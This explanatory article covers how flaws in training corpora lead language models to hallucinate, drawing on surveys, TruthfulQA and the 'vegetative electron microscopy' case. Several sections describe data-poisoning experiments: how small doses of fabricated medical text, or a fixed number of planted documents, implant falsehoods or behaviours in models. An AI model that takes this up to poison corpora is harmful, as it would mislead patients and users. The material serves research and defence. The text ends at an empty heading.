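# How Defects in Training Data Cause AI Hallucination: Noisy, Sparse, Outdated, Biased and Duplicated Data

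## What hallucination is and how training data can cause it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their sentences read well whether or not they are true. Researchers call a fluent output a hallucination when it is false or when the model's input does not support it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title that was plausible but wrong.

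Some of these falsehoods come from the corpus, the text a model learns from. According to *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026), the corpora of even small open models contain 2 to 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. All of Wikipedia is about 6 billion tokens, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the smallest of those corpora. Most of the rest comes from the open web, and there is too much of it to check by hand. It contains mistakes, gaps, outdated information, stereotypes and many duplicates, any of which can affect a model's answers.

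The word "hallucination" came from computer vision, where it once had a favourable sense and described how a program filled in missing detail when it sharpened a blurred picture. The standard definition for text, from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), is output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This suits summarising and translating, where there is always a source to compare with, but it suits a chatbot less well, since a person who asks who invented the telephone supplies no source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) widened the term to include conflict with real-world facts.

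Researchers still use the term "hallucination" loosely. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), only 35 per cent of recent hallucination papers define it as confident incorrectness, and researchers also apply it to reasoning errors and to outputs that merely express uncertainty. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose defining it as inaccurate modelling of a world, in a form the user can observe. Under their definition, testers must state which "world" they mean, such as a knowledge base or a single document. This requirement is useful even to those who reject the theory, because a hallucination rate means little unless one knows what the testers compared the output with.

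### Two ways of sorting hallucinations

A factuality error is an output that contradicts the real world or that nobody can verify against it. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness error is an output that contradicts or adds to the text the model was given. In their example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary moves it to the "mountain ranges of central Africa". They also count an answer as unfaithful if it ignores the user's instruction or contradicts itself, such as a solution that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

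The older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination depends only on how the output relates to its source text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. Ji and colleagues give the example of a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article says 2019. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor rules out. In their example, a summary of an article on the prospects of a COVID-19 vaccine adds that China has already started clinical trials. This addition may be true, so an output can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source, and Ji and colleagues allow that true additions can make a summary more informative.

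The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination only partly matches the one between faithfulness and factuality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) notes that intrinsic errors and faithfulness errors largely overlap. It describes extrinsic hallucination as text inconsistent with the training data, which is a different test from the one Ji and colleagues apply. Kalai and colleagues likewise use "extrinsic" for outputs that contradict the training data or external reality. "Factuality" and "faithfulness" are more stable terms because each specifies what to check the output against.

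Researchers disagree about whether unverifiable statements count as hallucinations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, count them all as hallucinations to keep the standard workable, but concede that some, such as a model's idea for a research paper, may be sensible.

### How a model learns from text

Pretraining, the first stage of training, repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. The result is a base model. Developers usually then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, often pairs of an input and a desired answer.

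The quantity that pretraining drives down is the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues write it for whole texts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the training text, $x$ is a text drawn from it, and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to that text. In words: draw a text from the training distribution, take the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, flip the sign, and average over many draws. The loss is low when the model finds the training text unsurprising. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the logarithm turns the formula into a sum over single predictions:

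$$-\log \hat{p}(x) = \sum_{i} -\log \hat{p}(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th token. Predicting each next token well and giving the whole text a high probability are therefore the same task.

Neither formula refers to the world outside the text. Suppose that in some corpus the words "The capital of Australia is" are followed by "Canberra" nine times in ten and by "Sydney" once in ten. A model that reproduces those odds has an average loss of 0.325 (using natural logarithms). A model that puts 99 per cent on Canberra and 1 per cent on Sydney is closer to the truth but has a higher loss, 0.470. Training would push the second model back towards the odds in the corpus, because the loss is lowest where $\hat{p}$ equals $p$. Alansari and Luqman (2025) make the general point in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that the usual training objective does not explicitly penalise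 factual inconsistency.

The example leaves out the effect of context. A model predicts each word from all the text before it, so it can learn that "Sydney" turns up in careless forum posts and "Canberra" in encyclopaedias, and assign the two answers different probabilities in each setting. But it is still learning which writers give which answer, because the loss doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

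Text that agrees with the corpus is often true, which is why these models are useful. Each time a sentence appears in training, it shifts the model's parameters slightly. If hundreds of documents state the same fact in different words, the shifts add up until the model can recall the fact when asked. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom err on facts that many texts mention, such as Einstein's birthday. In the earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucination on facts that tend to appear more than once. But the loss treats a popular error the same way as a fact, so repetition makes the error easy to recall too.

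Knowledge stored in a model's parameters also explains how training data can cause errors in tasks that supply their own source text. Ji and colleagues cite work by Longpre and others, who found that large pretrained models may rely more on what they learned in training than on the input. A summary can therefore include a familiar but incorrect statement even when the source document contains the correct one.

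Training data is not the only cause of hallucination. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, though there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, counts letters reliably. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3's error comes from the model rather than the data. The models receive the word as tokens, which are chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as separate letters. R1 gets around this by writing the letters out.

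The way benchmarks are graded also contributes to hallucination. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that gives that answer. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a base model would make errors even if its training data contained none.

### Five defects in training data

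Five properties of a corpus can lead to hallucination. The examples here are invented.

- Noisy data contains false statements, garbled text, or answers that their inputs do not support. A travel blog puts the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, and a model sends a tourist there.
- Sparse data is data in which a fact or a whole field appears seldom or never. One parish newsletter gives the founding year of a village choir as 1931, and a model answers 1947.
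- Outdated data was true when its authors wrote it and no longer is. Every article about a town names Ortega as mayor, Ortega lost the last election, and a model still names Ortega.
- Biased data ties social groups to particular traits, roles or places more strongly than the case at hand warrants. A model condenses "The engineer left early because of a headache" to "He left early."
- Duplicated data contains the same or nearly the same text many times. A hotel's cancellation policy stands on 40,000 pages, and a model that should describe the hotel's garden recites the policy.

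Fact-checking every sentence in the corpus would catch the blog about Lyon but little else. The newsletter is right about the choir, but there is too little of it. The articles about Ortega were accurate when they were published. A link between engineers and men may reflect real employment figures and still be wrong about the engineer in question, which is why the definition of biased data depends on the case at hand. Every word of the duplicated cancellation policy may be correct. These four problems come from how often a text occurs, when it was written, or what the model carries over to a new case, so deleting false statements will not fix them.

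The defects also overlap. A misprint that thousands of sites copy is both noisy and duplicated. When a city changes mayor, coverage of the new one is sparse at first, so a model's outdated answer is partly due to the old name appearing more often. A stereotype can persist because the corpus has few examples that contradict it. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes its own scheme as an analytical abstraction whose categories may overlap.

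### How the surveys divide the causes

Survey researchers have classified the data-related causes of hallucination in several ways, partly because they were considering different systems. Ji and colleagues wrote mainly about models built for a single task. They identify the main cause in the data as source-reference divergence, which means that the example answer in the training set contains information that its input does not. Careless data collection can cause this. In WikiBio, a dataset that pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence, 62 per cent of the sentences contain information missing from the box. Divergence can also be inherent in the task, as in small talk, where a good reply often adds something new. The other data problem they identify is unfiltered duplicates.

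Huang and colleagues consider general-purpose models and focus mostly on the corpus. They list imitative falsehoods (false answers that a model gives because its training text often contains them), societal biases, and the knowledge boundary (specialised or recent knowledge that the corpus lacks). They also list inferior alignment data, meaning poor examples in later training, such as answers that teach facts absent from the pretraining data.

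| Survey | Noisy | Sparse | Outdated | Biased | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | source-reference divergence | no category | no category | no category | unfiltered duplicates |
| Huang and colleagues, later text | imitative falsehoods; inferior alignment data | knowledge boundary | knowledge boundary | societal biases | in a table caption only |
| Cossio | dataset quality; source-reference divergence | knowledge boundary | outdated training data | inadequate representation and biases | no category |
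| Lamba and colleagues | low-quality data; ambiguous or conflicting data | under inference, as extrapolation | no category | biased training data | under training, as memorisation |
| Alansari and Luqman | imitative falsehoods; conflicting sources | missing domain knowledge; rare facts | outdated facts | social biases | over-represented data |

The classification of duplication is the least settled. Early versions of the survey by Huang and colleagues listed "duplication bias" as a separate type. In their example, a corpus repeats many times that the most common red fruits are red apples, watermelon, cherries and strawberries, and a model asked for red fruits other than apples lists red apples first. The later text drops the type and mentions it only in a table caption, but Brunello (2026) still includes it among the flaws of training data. The treatment by Lamba and colleagues is also defensible,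 because repetition is a property of the corpus but memorising happens during training, so the problem can be classified under either.

Researchers disagree more sharply about bias. Huang and colleagues treat it as a source of hallucination. In their example, a model assumes a nurse is a woman although the user's text gives no gender, which adds something the input does not support. Zhang and colleagues list bias as a separate problem from hallucination, and illustrate it with a model that describes a typical elementary school teacher as a patient, nurturing woman. The difference between these examples removes much of the conflict. The model made something up about a particular nurse, which is a faithfulness error on any definition. When asked to describe a type of person, the teacher, it answered with a stereotype that isn't clearly false of anyone.

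None of these surveys tests its own categories. Cossio supports each cause with citations. Lamba and colleagues narrowed 157 candidate articles to 30, and their table of causes cites one paper for each path from a root cause through a trigger to a visible error. The surveys' worked examples tend to assume what would need to be shown. The one about red fruit begins by supposing that the corpus repeats the sentence, and Huang and colleagues give no count from a real corpus and no comparison with a model that never saw the repetitions. The surveys are good guides to what researchers suspect, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular defect produced a particular error.

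### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest study to run on an existing model checks whether its errors on questions about a fact or a pairing of words vary with how often that fact or pairing occurs in the training text. This requires access to the corpus, or to something close to it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by McKenna and others in which models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models were more likely to answer "yes" when the second sentence was affirmed in their training data. A correlation like this can show that a pattern holds across thousands of questions in a full-sized model, but it cannot by itself show cause, since rare facts may be harder for other reasons, such as obscure names or intricate wording.

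Researchers can test directly whether a data defect causes hallucination by training the same model twice, on corpora that differ only in that defect, such as a set of planted falsehoods or repeated passages, and comparing the outputs. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference must come from the altered data. The results may not generalize, however. Pretraining a large model is expensive, so these experiments often use small models or alter only the fine-tuning data, and planted defects may not resemble those that occur naturally.

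Researchers can test what triggers a hallucination without training a model, by changing one detail of the input. They keep the model and the rest of the text fixed, swap a single element such as a person's name, and check whether the output changes. If changing only the name in an article changes the nationality given in the summary, then the name triggered that change. This test isolates the trigger but doesn't show where the model learned the association, which might be the corpus, the fine-tuning examples or both. Showing that the training data is responsible also requires evidence about what that data contains.

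Kalai and Vempala derived a lower bound on hallucination that does not depend on a model's architecture or the quality of its data. The bound applies to any calibrated model, including models that nobody has built yet. A model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it assigns match how often things turn out that way. The bound covers only arbitrary facts, whose truth cannot be inferred from patterns in the training data. It gives a minimum rate of error and cannot explain why a model gave one wrong answer and not another. Kalai and colleagues do not formally analyze the effect of false text in the corpus. They regard the statistical point as self-evident and cite studies in which language models replicated errors from their training data.

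## Noisy data: medical falsehoods in a training corpus

A model may learn to repeat false statements in its training corpus, but finding out how much false text is needed takes an experiment. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a clean corpus and on copies containing false medical text, then compared what the models wrote.

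The corpus was The Pile, a public collection that combines web pages with Wikipedia, court opinions and papers from PubMed, the US biomedical research database. Alber and colleagues chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, these topics appear over 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5 per cent of its documents. The researchers replaced some of the training text with fabricated articles on 30 of the topics and kept the other 30 as controls.

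The supplement to their paper describes seven models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained only on the original corpus. For the other six, fabricated articles made up 0.5 or 1 per cent of all training tokens. Further experiments covered only vaccines, used far smaller proportions of fabricated text, and included models with 4 billion parameters trained on 104.7 billion tokens. All the models were base models and were small by current standards.

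To measure harm, the researchers gave each model an opening, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks", and had it continue the text. Medical experts then reviewed the results. The first round covered 5,400 passages, according to a New Scientist article that Kowatek reposted as *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*. The altered models produced harmful text more often than the clean one, even on topics the fabricated articles did not cover. They generated claims that COVID-19 vaccines and antidepressants are ineffective and that metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, can treat asthma.

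News reports give the results for the smaller doses as either absolute rates or increases, which are easy to confuse. TechSpot reports that at a dose of 0.001 per cent, over 7 per cent of the model's answers contained false information. An Ars Technica article, which Kowatek reposted as *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, gives the same figure, and over 10 per cent for a dose of 0.01 per cent. The paper itself, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, reports that replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens with false text led to a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

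The 4.8 per cent increase is almost certainly in percentage points. Carew, a physician who summarised the paper, gives the P value for the increase as 0.038. If the clean model wrote harmful text in 10 per cent of passages, a relative increase of 4.8 per cent would bring the rate to only 10.5 per cent. The reviewers would have needed about 25,000 passages from each model for that difference to reach that P value, and they read only hundreds. Subtracting 4.8 from 7 does not give the clean model's rate, because the 4.8 is for the 4-billion-parameter model and the news reports do not specify which model produced the 7.

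| False share of all training tokens | Subject of the false text | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | one of the three medical fields | more harmful passages than the clean model | direction only |
| 0.01% | vaccines | over 10% of answers | absolute rate |
| 0.001% | vaccines | over 7% of answers | absolute rate |
| 0.001%, 4-billion-parameter model | vaccines | up by 4.8 | increase over the clean model, almost certainly in percentage points |

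The result at the lowest dose is fairly weak evidence on its own, because a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 26 tries if the false text had no effect. The higher rate at ten times that dose makes a real effect more plausible.

### Why so small a share matters

A share of 0.001 per cent sounds negligible because it compares the false text with the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines. Recipes and computer code do little to correct a false statement about vaccine safety. The more useful comparison is with the other text on the same topic. If a share $t$ of the corpus is sound text about a topic, and false text about it takes up a share $f$ that used to cover other subjects, then the false share of the topic is

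$$\frac{f}{t+f}$$

The 60 topics appear in 4.5 per cent of The Pile's documents, or about 0.075 per cent for an average topic. If the share of tokens is the same, a corpus of 100 billion tokens has 75 million on an average topic. One million added false tokens would make up 1.3 per cent of the text on that topic. For a topic fifty times rarer, with 1.5 million tokens of sound text, the same million would make up 40 per cent. Both percentages are probably too low, since a page that mentions a disease once is mostly about something else. In The Pile, common conditions such as depression and stroke come up most often and the names of particular drugs least often, so the same amount of false text would make up a larger share of the text about a drug.

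This calculation doesn't explain why the models also got worse on the control topics. Perhaps the fabricated articles changed how the models continued medical prose in general, but the experiment cannot confirm that.

The number of documents may matter as well as their share. Anthropic found that a near-constant number of documents can implant a behaviour at any model size, which suggests this, although the behaviour was writing gibberish, not stating a false fact. For false facts, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a direct test on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 40 false facts and varied the number of documents for each. The "belief rate", their measure of how far the model accepted the facts, rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500.

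### What the benchmarks missed

The altered models' scores on standard tests were indistinguishable from the clean model's. The tests included MedQA, which has 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams, and four other medical benchmarks. This is probably because exam questions are multiple-choice and cover all of medicine, so falsehoods about a few topics have little effect on the scores. A developer who looked only at these scores would have no reason to suspect the corpus.

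Alber and colleagues tried three common repairs, none of which significantly reduced the harmful output. They told the 4-billion-parameter model to keep to evidence-based medicine, and separately gave it relevant PubMed abstracts. They also used 16,407 medical questions and answers to fine-tune a model that had received a 0.1 per cent dose of falsehoods. They caution that base models are poor at following instructions and using extra text, so the first two repairs might work better on a finished chatbot.

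Checking the model's output against a knowledge graph worked better. A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as linked pairs, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. Alber and colleagues used one with 416,302 links. Their program extracts each medical claim from a passage, looks for the nearest match in the graph, and flags the passage if the graph does not support the claim. It caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages. About one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. The program also flags true claims that are missing from the graph. It does not correct the model itself, so every answer needs checking.

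### Falsehoods nobody planted

Most false text in a real corpus is there because its writer believed it, was joking or was telling a story. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested what models learn from such text, using 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions covered 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, falsely answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles a lot may cause arthritis.

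Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods and expected them to increase with size. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should make fewer mistakes in multiplication, which come from learning too little, and repeat more superstitions, which it has learned all too well. The results for GPT-3 agreed:

| GPT-3 parameters | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
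|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

A prompt that encouraged truthful answers raised the largest model to 58 per cent. A human participant with internet access scored 94.

Some of the decline comes from the scoring, because Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as true, along with true replies that did not answer the question, and the small models gave many of these. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative was slightly higher for the largest model than for the smallest. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which did not allow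 evasive answers.

Lin and colleagues discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which could also have lowered its score. That left 437 questions, and they added 380 that they had not tested on the model. On those 380, the largest model still scored below the smallest. In the separate GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used to select questions, the share of true answers fell from 43.6 to 26.8 per cent as model size increased. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, so the form of the questions does not explain their lower scores on the originals. None of these checks measured how often the false answers occur in the training text, so the link to the corpus remains an inference, though a well-supported one.

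The finding that larger models are less truthful soon stopped being a general rule. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences, and an Anthropic model trained to answer as if it had been given a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. At the largest sizes, both models' scores rose with size again. Without this extra training, Anthropic's model still became less truthful as it grew, which is good evidence that the later training made the difference. This also suggests that the larger models had learned many of the true answers along with the popular false ones, and that later training affected which they gave.

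Models have since improved much faster than Lin and colleagues' simple extrapolation suggested, which put an InstructGPT model with $10^{20}$ parameters at only 48 per cent. In *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, scored about 85 after it rewrote its answers using retrieved documents. Retrieval accounts for some of the improvement, and newer models may have seen the questions, which have been public since 2021. Still, models do seem to have become better at avoiding common misconceptions. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven myths tested, even when the user wrote as a convinced believer.

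Well-known vaccine myths have many published rebuttals, and developers can train models to reject them specifically. Fine-tuning may have failed in Alber and colleagues' experiment, however, because the general medical questions used for it did not cover the particular claims in the fabricated articles.

Size has a mixed effect even on base models. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as small models improved at common-sense reasoning, but above a certain size both rose together. That size ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, depending on the family. The comparison did not include GPT-3, whose truthfulness kept falling as model size increased to 175 billion parameters.

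### When the corpus contains both versions

The same corpus that contains a superstition usually contains a rebuttal, and researchers don't yet have a full account of which one a model will give. The training loss favours whichever version is more common in a given context. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether anything else matters, by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability that the model gave to all the solutions in question:

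$$s = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that Krestnikov's error-writing program could have produced for that problem. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50 per cent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent, a modest preference for the truth. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8 per cent, which shows no such preference. Models of up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast. With consistent errors, the model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did.

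Random errors also do less harm than consistent ones because they split the probability among many wrong answers. If ten wrong answers share half of the probability equally, each gets 5 per cent, while the correct answer gets 50 per cent. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8 per cent of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5 per cent after training with consistent ones.

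Popular misconceptions resemble the consistent errors because people repeat them in the same form, such as seven years of bad luck for breaking a mirror, whereas mistakes in multiplication vary. The analogy has limits, since the models were small and the text was mostly mathematical. Krestnikov also found, but could not explain, one single-rule error that the models partly discounted. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs agreed with the main result, however. When half the text consistently replaced one country or city with another, such as France with Japan, the models showed no preference for the true version.

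A model can also use context to separate true statements from false ones. If false statements tend to appear together, one false statement makes it more likely that the next is false too, and a model that learns this pattern will predict the text better. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports such clustering in news articles, where two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. These labels only loosely measure misinformation, because they record whether an article presents an event as real, not whether the article is right.

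The source of a statement can be a similar clue. Krestnikov cites work by Li and others, who found that models trained on conflicting statements tend to follow the more formal text. Formality is an unreliable guide, though, since a false article can be as formal as a true one. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models favored more credible sources when documents in the prompt disagreed, but this does not establish that they give credible sources more weight during training.

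More pretraining does not steadily fix this. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests whether a model follows what is true or what sounds true. The researchers showed models examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true.

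A model can also retain a true fact after it has learned to give a false version. One experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) removed the true statements about each target fact from the training set and added 800 false ones. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then gave the false answer to all 55 direct prompts, including 11 that supplied the truth. Yet it chose the true answer in 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions and rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them. A milder test used only eight false documents per country after much stronger training on the truth, and the model made 2,519 of 2,520 choices correctly. Testing with only one type of question can therefore make a falsehood look either firmly learned or absent.

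### Filtering by quality

Developers can try to remove unreliable text before training. Alber and colleagues sorted The Pile's components by how easily false text could enter them. They classed PubMed and court opinions, which have reviewers or official authors, as stable, and open web pages, forums and user-made subtitles as vulnerable. Most of the corpus's medical text comes from PubMed, but a significant part comes from the open web. Filtering by source would therefore reduce the risk but also remove some sound text.

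The evidence that filtering makes models more truthful is suggestive but not conclusive. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model whose developers filtered its data more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources, was among the models whose TruthfulQA scores rose with size again. Amin found no initial decline in the Phi and Qwen3 families, whose developers curated their data. But Qwen3's developers also changed other parts of its training, and Amin acknowledges that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of curation. A stronger test would train the same model on filtered and unfiltered versions of one corpus.

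Fine-tuning data seems to need an especially high standard of accuracy. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples in four domains. With only 10 per cent of examples incorrect, the model gave significantly more dangerous and misaligned answers than the original. Its behaviour improved markedly once at least half the examples were correct, but it approached the original's safety only when at least 90 per cent were. When few examples were correct, subtle errors tended to do more damage than obvious ones.

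Subtle errors are also harder for a filter to find. A filter can look for documents that disagree with the rest, but Krestnikov points out that coordinated errors would get past filters that rely on diversity. Such a filter would mostly remove scattered mistakes, which the models in that study already partly discounted.

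## Noisy data: a scanning error that became a scientific term

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real laboratory technique, but by April 2025 the phrase appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar, and several language models produced it when prompted with text that led up to it. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, attribute the phrase to two unrelated accidents. Unlike a popular myth, it did not begin as something people believed.

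The first error happened when two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* were scanned. In one of them, from 1959, a line about the "vegetative cell wall" of bacteria in the left column sits beside a line mentioning "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across both columns produces "vegetative electron microscopy". Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers, suggested this source, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*.

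The second accident was a slip in Persian, where the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, had "vegetative electron microscopy" in their English captions and abstracts, apparently a mistake for "scanning electron microscopy", a very common technique. The publisher MDPI later made that correction in one paper, which supports this explanation.

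The phrase became more common in the 2020s. A Russian chemist pointed it out in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers, and Magazinov found that most of the papers containing it had authors from Iran. He suspected that a language model had learned the phrase from the 1959 scan and that a network of fraudsters had then plagiarised the model's text. This fits the timing, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. But the Persian slip or copying from one paper to the next could also explain the same papers without any AI. Nobody knows how many of the 22 papers got the phrase from a model.

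The term passed peer review. Springer Nature retracted one of the papers in 2024, and its notice listed "nonstandard phrases" among several concerns. Elsevier at first defended the wording in a paper on bacterial cellulose as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

### Testing the models

To find out which models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave models of different ages snippets of the 1950s papers and checked whether each continued with the nonsense phrase or with something sensible. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, and so did the newer GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The older GPT-2 and Google's BERT did not. In a test of one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all gave the phrase, and they were 2.2 times more likely than the next alternative.

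The change between GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested that the phrase came from data used to train only the newer model. The researchers concluded that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, was the most likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* explains that they could do so only because OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 named the archive. Common Crawl supplied over 80 per cent of GPT-3's tokens, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*.

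This is a reasonable inference, but GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in size as well as data. Its largest version had over a hundred times as many parameters, and larger models tend to reproduce more of their training text word for word. The same line might have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 memorizing it. BERT is also a weak comparison because it was trained to fill gaps in a text rather than to continue one. The test also can't show which of the two accidents gave GPT-3 the phrase. The papers from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3, so it could have learned the phrase from them, from the scans or from both.

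The source of the phrase is even less certain for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, because their developers keep the training data secret. Both may have learned it from Common Crawl or from papers published since. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the phrase may now be "permanently embedded" in AI systems, but its presence in two later models is not enough to show that.

There seems to be no published retest on 2026 models. Reusing the original snippets would not be enough, because news coverage has since put the phrase on many more web pages, along with the explanation that it is nonsense. Researchers should also ask the models what the phrase means, since a new model might complete the 1959 line with it and still identify it as an error.

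### Searching a corpus for exact words

If the corpus is open, anyone can search it for the phrase. Reading trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, a kind of alphabetical index to every position in a text.

The word "banana" shows how the index works. It has six endings, counting the whole word, which in alphabetical order are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The two that begin with "an", ana and anana, are next to each other in the list, and each marks a place where "an" occurs. To count a phrase, the program only has to find the first and last entries that begin with it, which it does by repeatedly halving the list. For 1.4 trillion tokens that takes about 40 halvings, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds. Building the index took one large computer about two days. The index needs 7 bytes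 per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for its place in the order.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, use a compressed index that is 44 per cent of the size of the text. Their public search page covers The Pile and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. They estimate that indexing the whole of Common Crawl would take 1,200 days on one machine, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines. Finding the phrase in the full archive would still not show that GPT-3 was trained on it, because OpenAI used only a selection from Common Crawl.

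OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer instead of a phrase chosen by the user. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes all their training data, some 3.2 billion documents. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The program finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data, and keeps the longest version of each.
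2. It narrows these down to the most distinctive, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight.

The second step scores a stretch by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens:

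$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = p(w_1) \times p(w_2) \times \dots \times p(w_n)$$

Here $p(w_i)$ is the share of all training tokens that are $w_i$. Longer stretches and rarer words lower the score, and the program keeps the stretches with the lowest scores. The first three steps, which need the most computation, take 4.46 seconds for an average answer.

OLMoTrace has already helped to explain a hallucination, something outsiders could not have done for GPT-4o. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although Ai2 says its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. According to HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, Ai2 traced the false date to examples used in later training and took this into account when it refined its 32-billion-parameter model.

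### Why a match does not prove the cause

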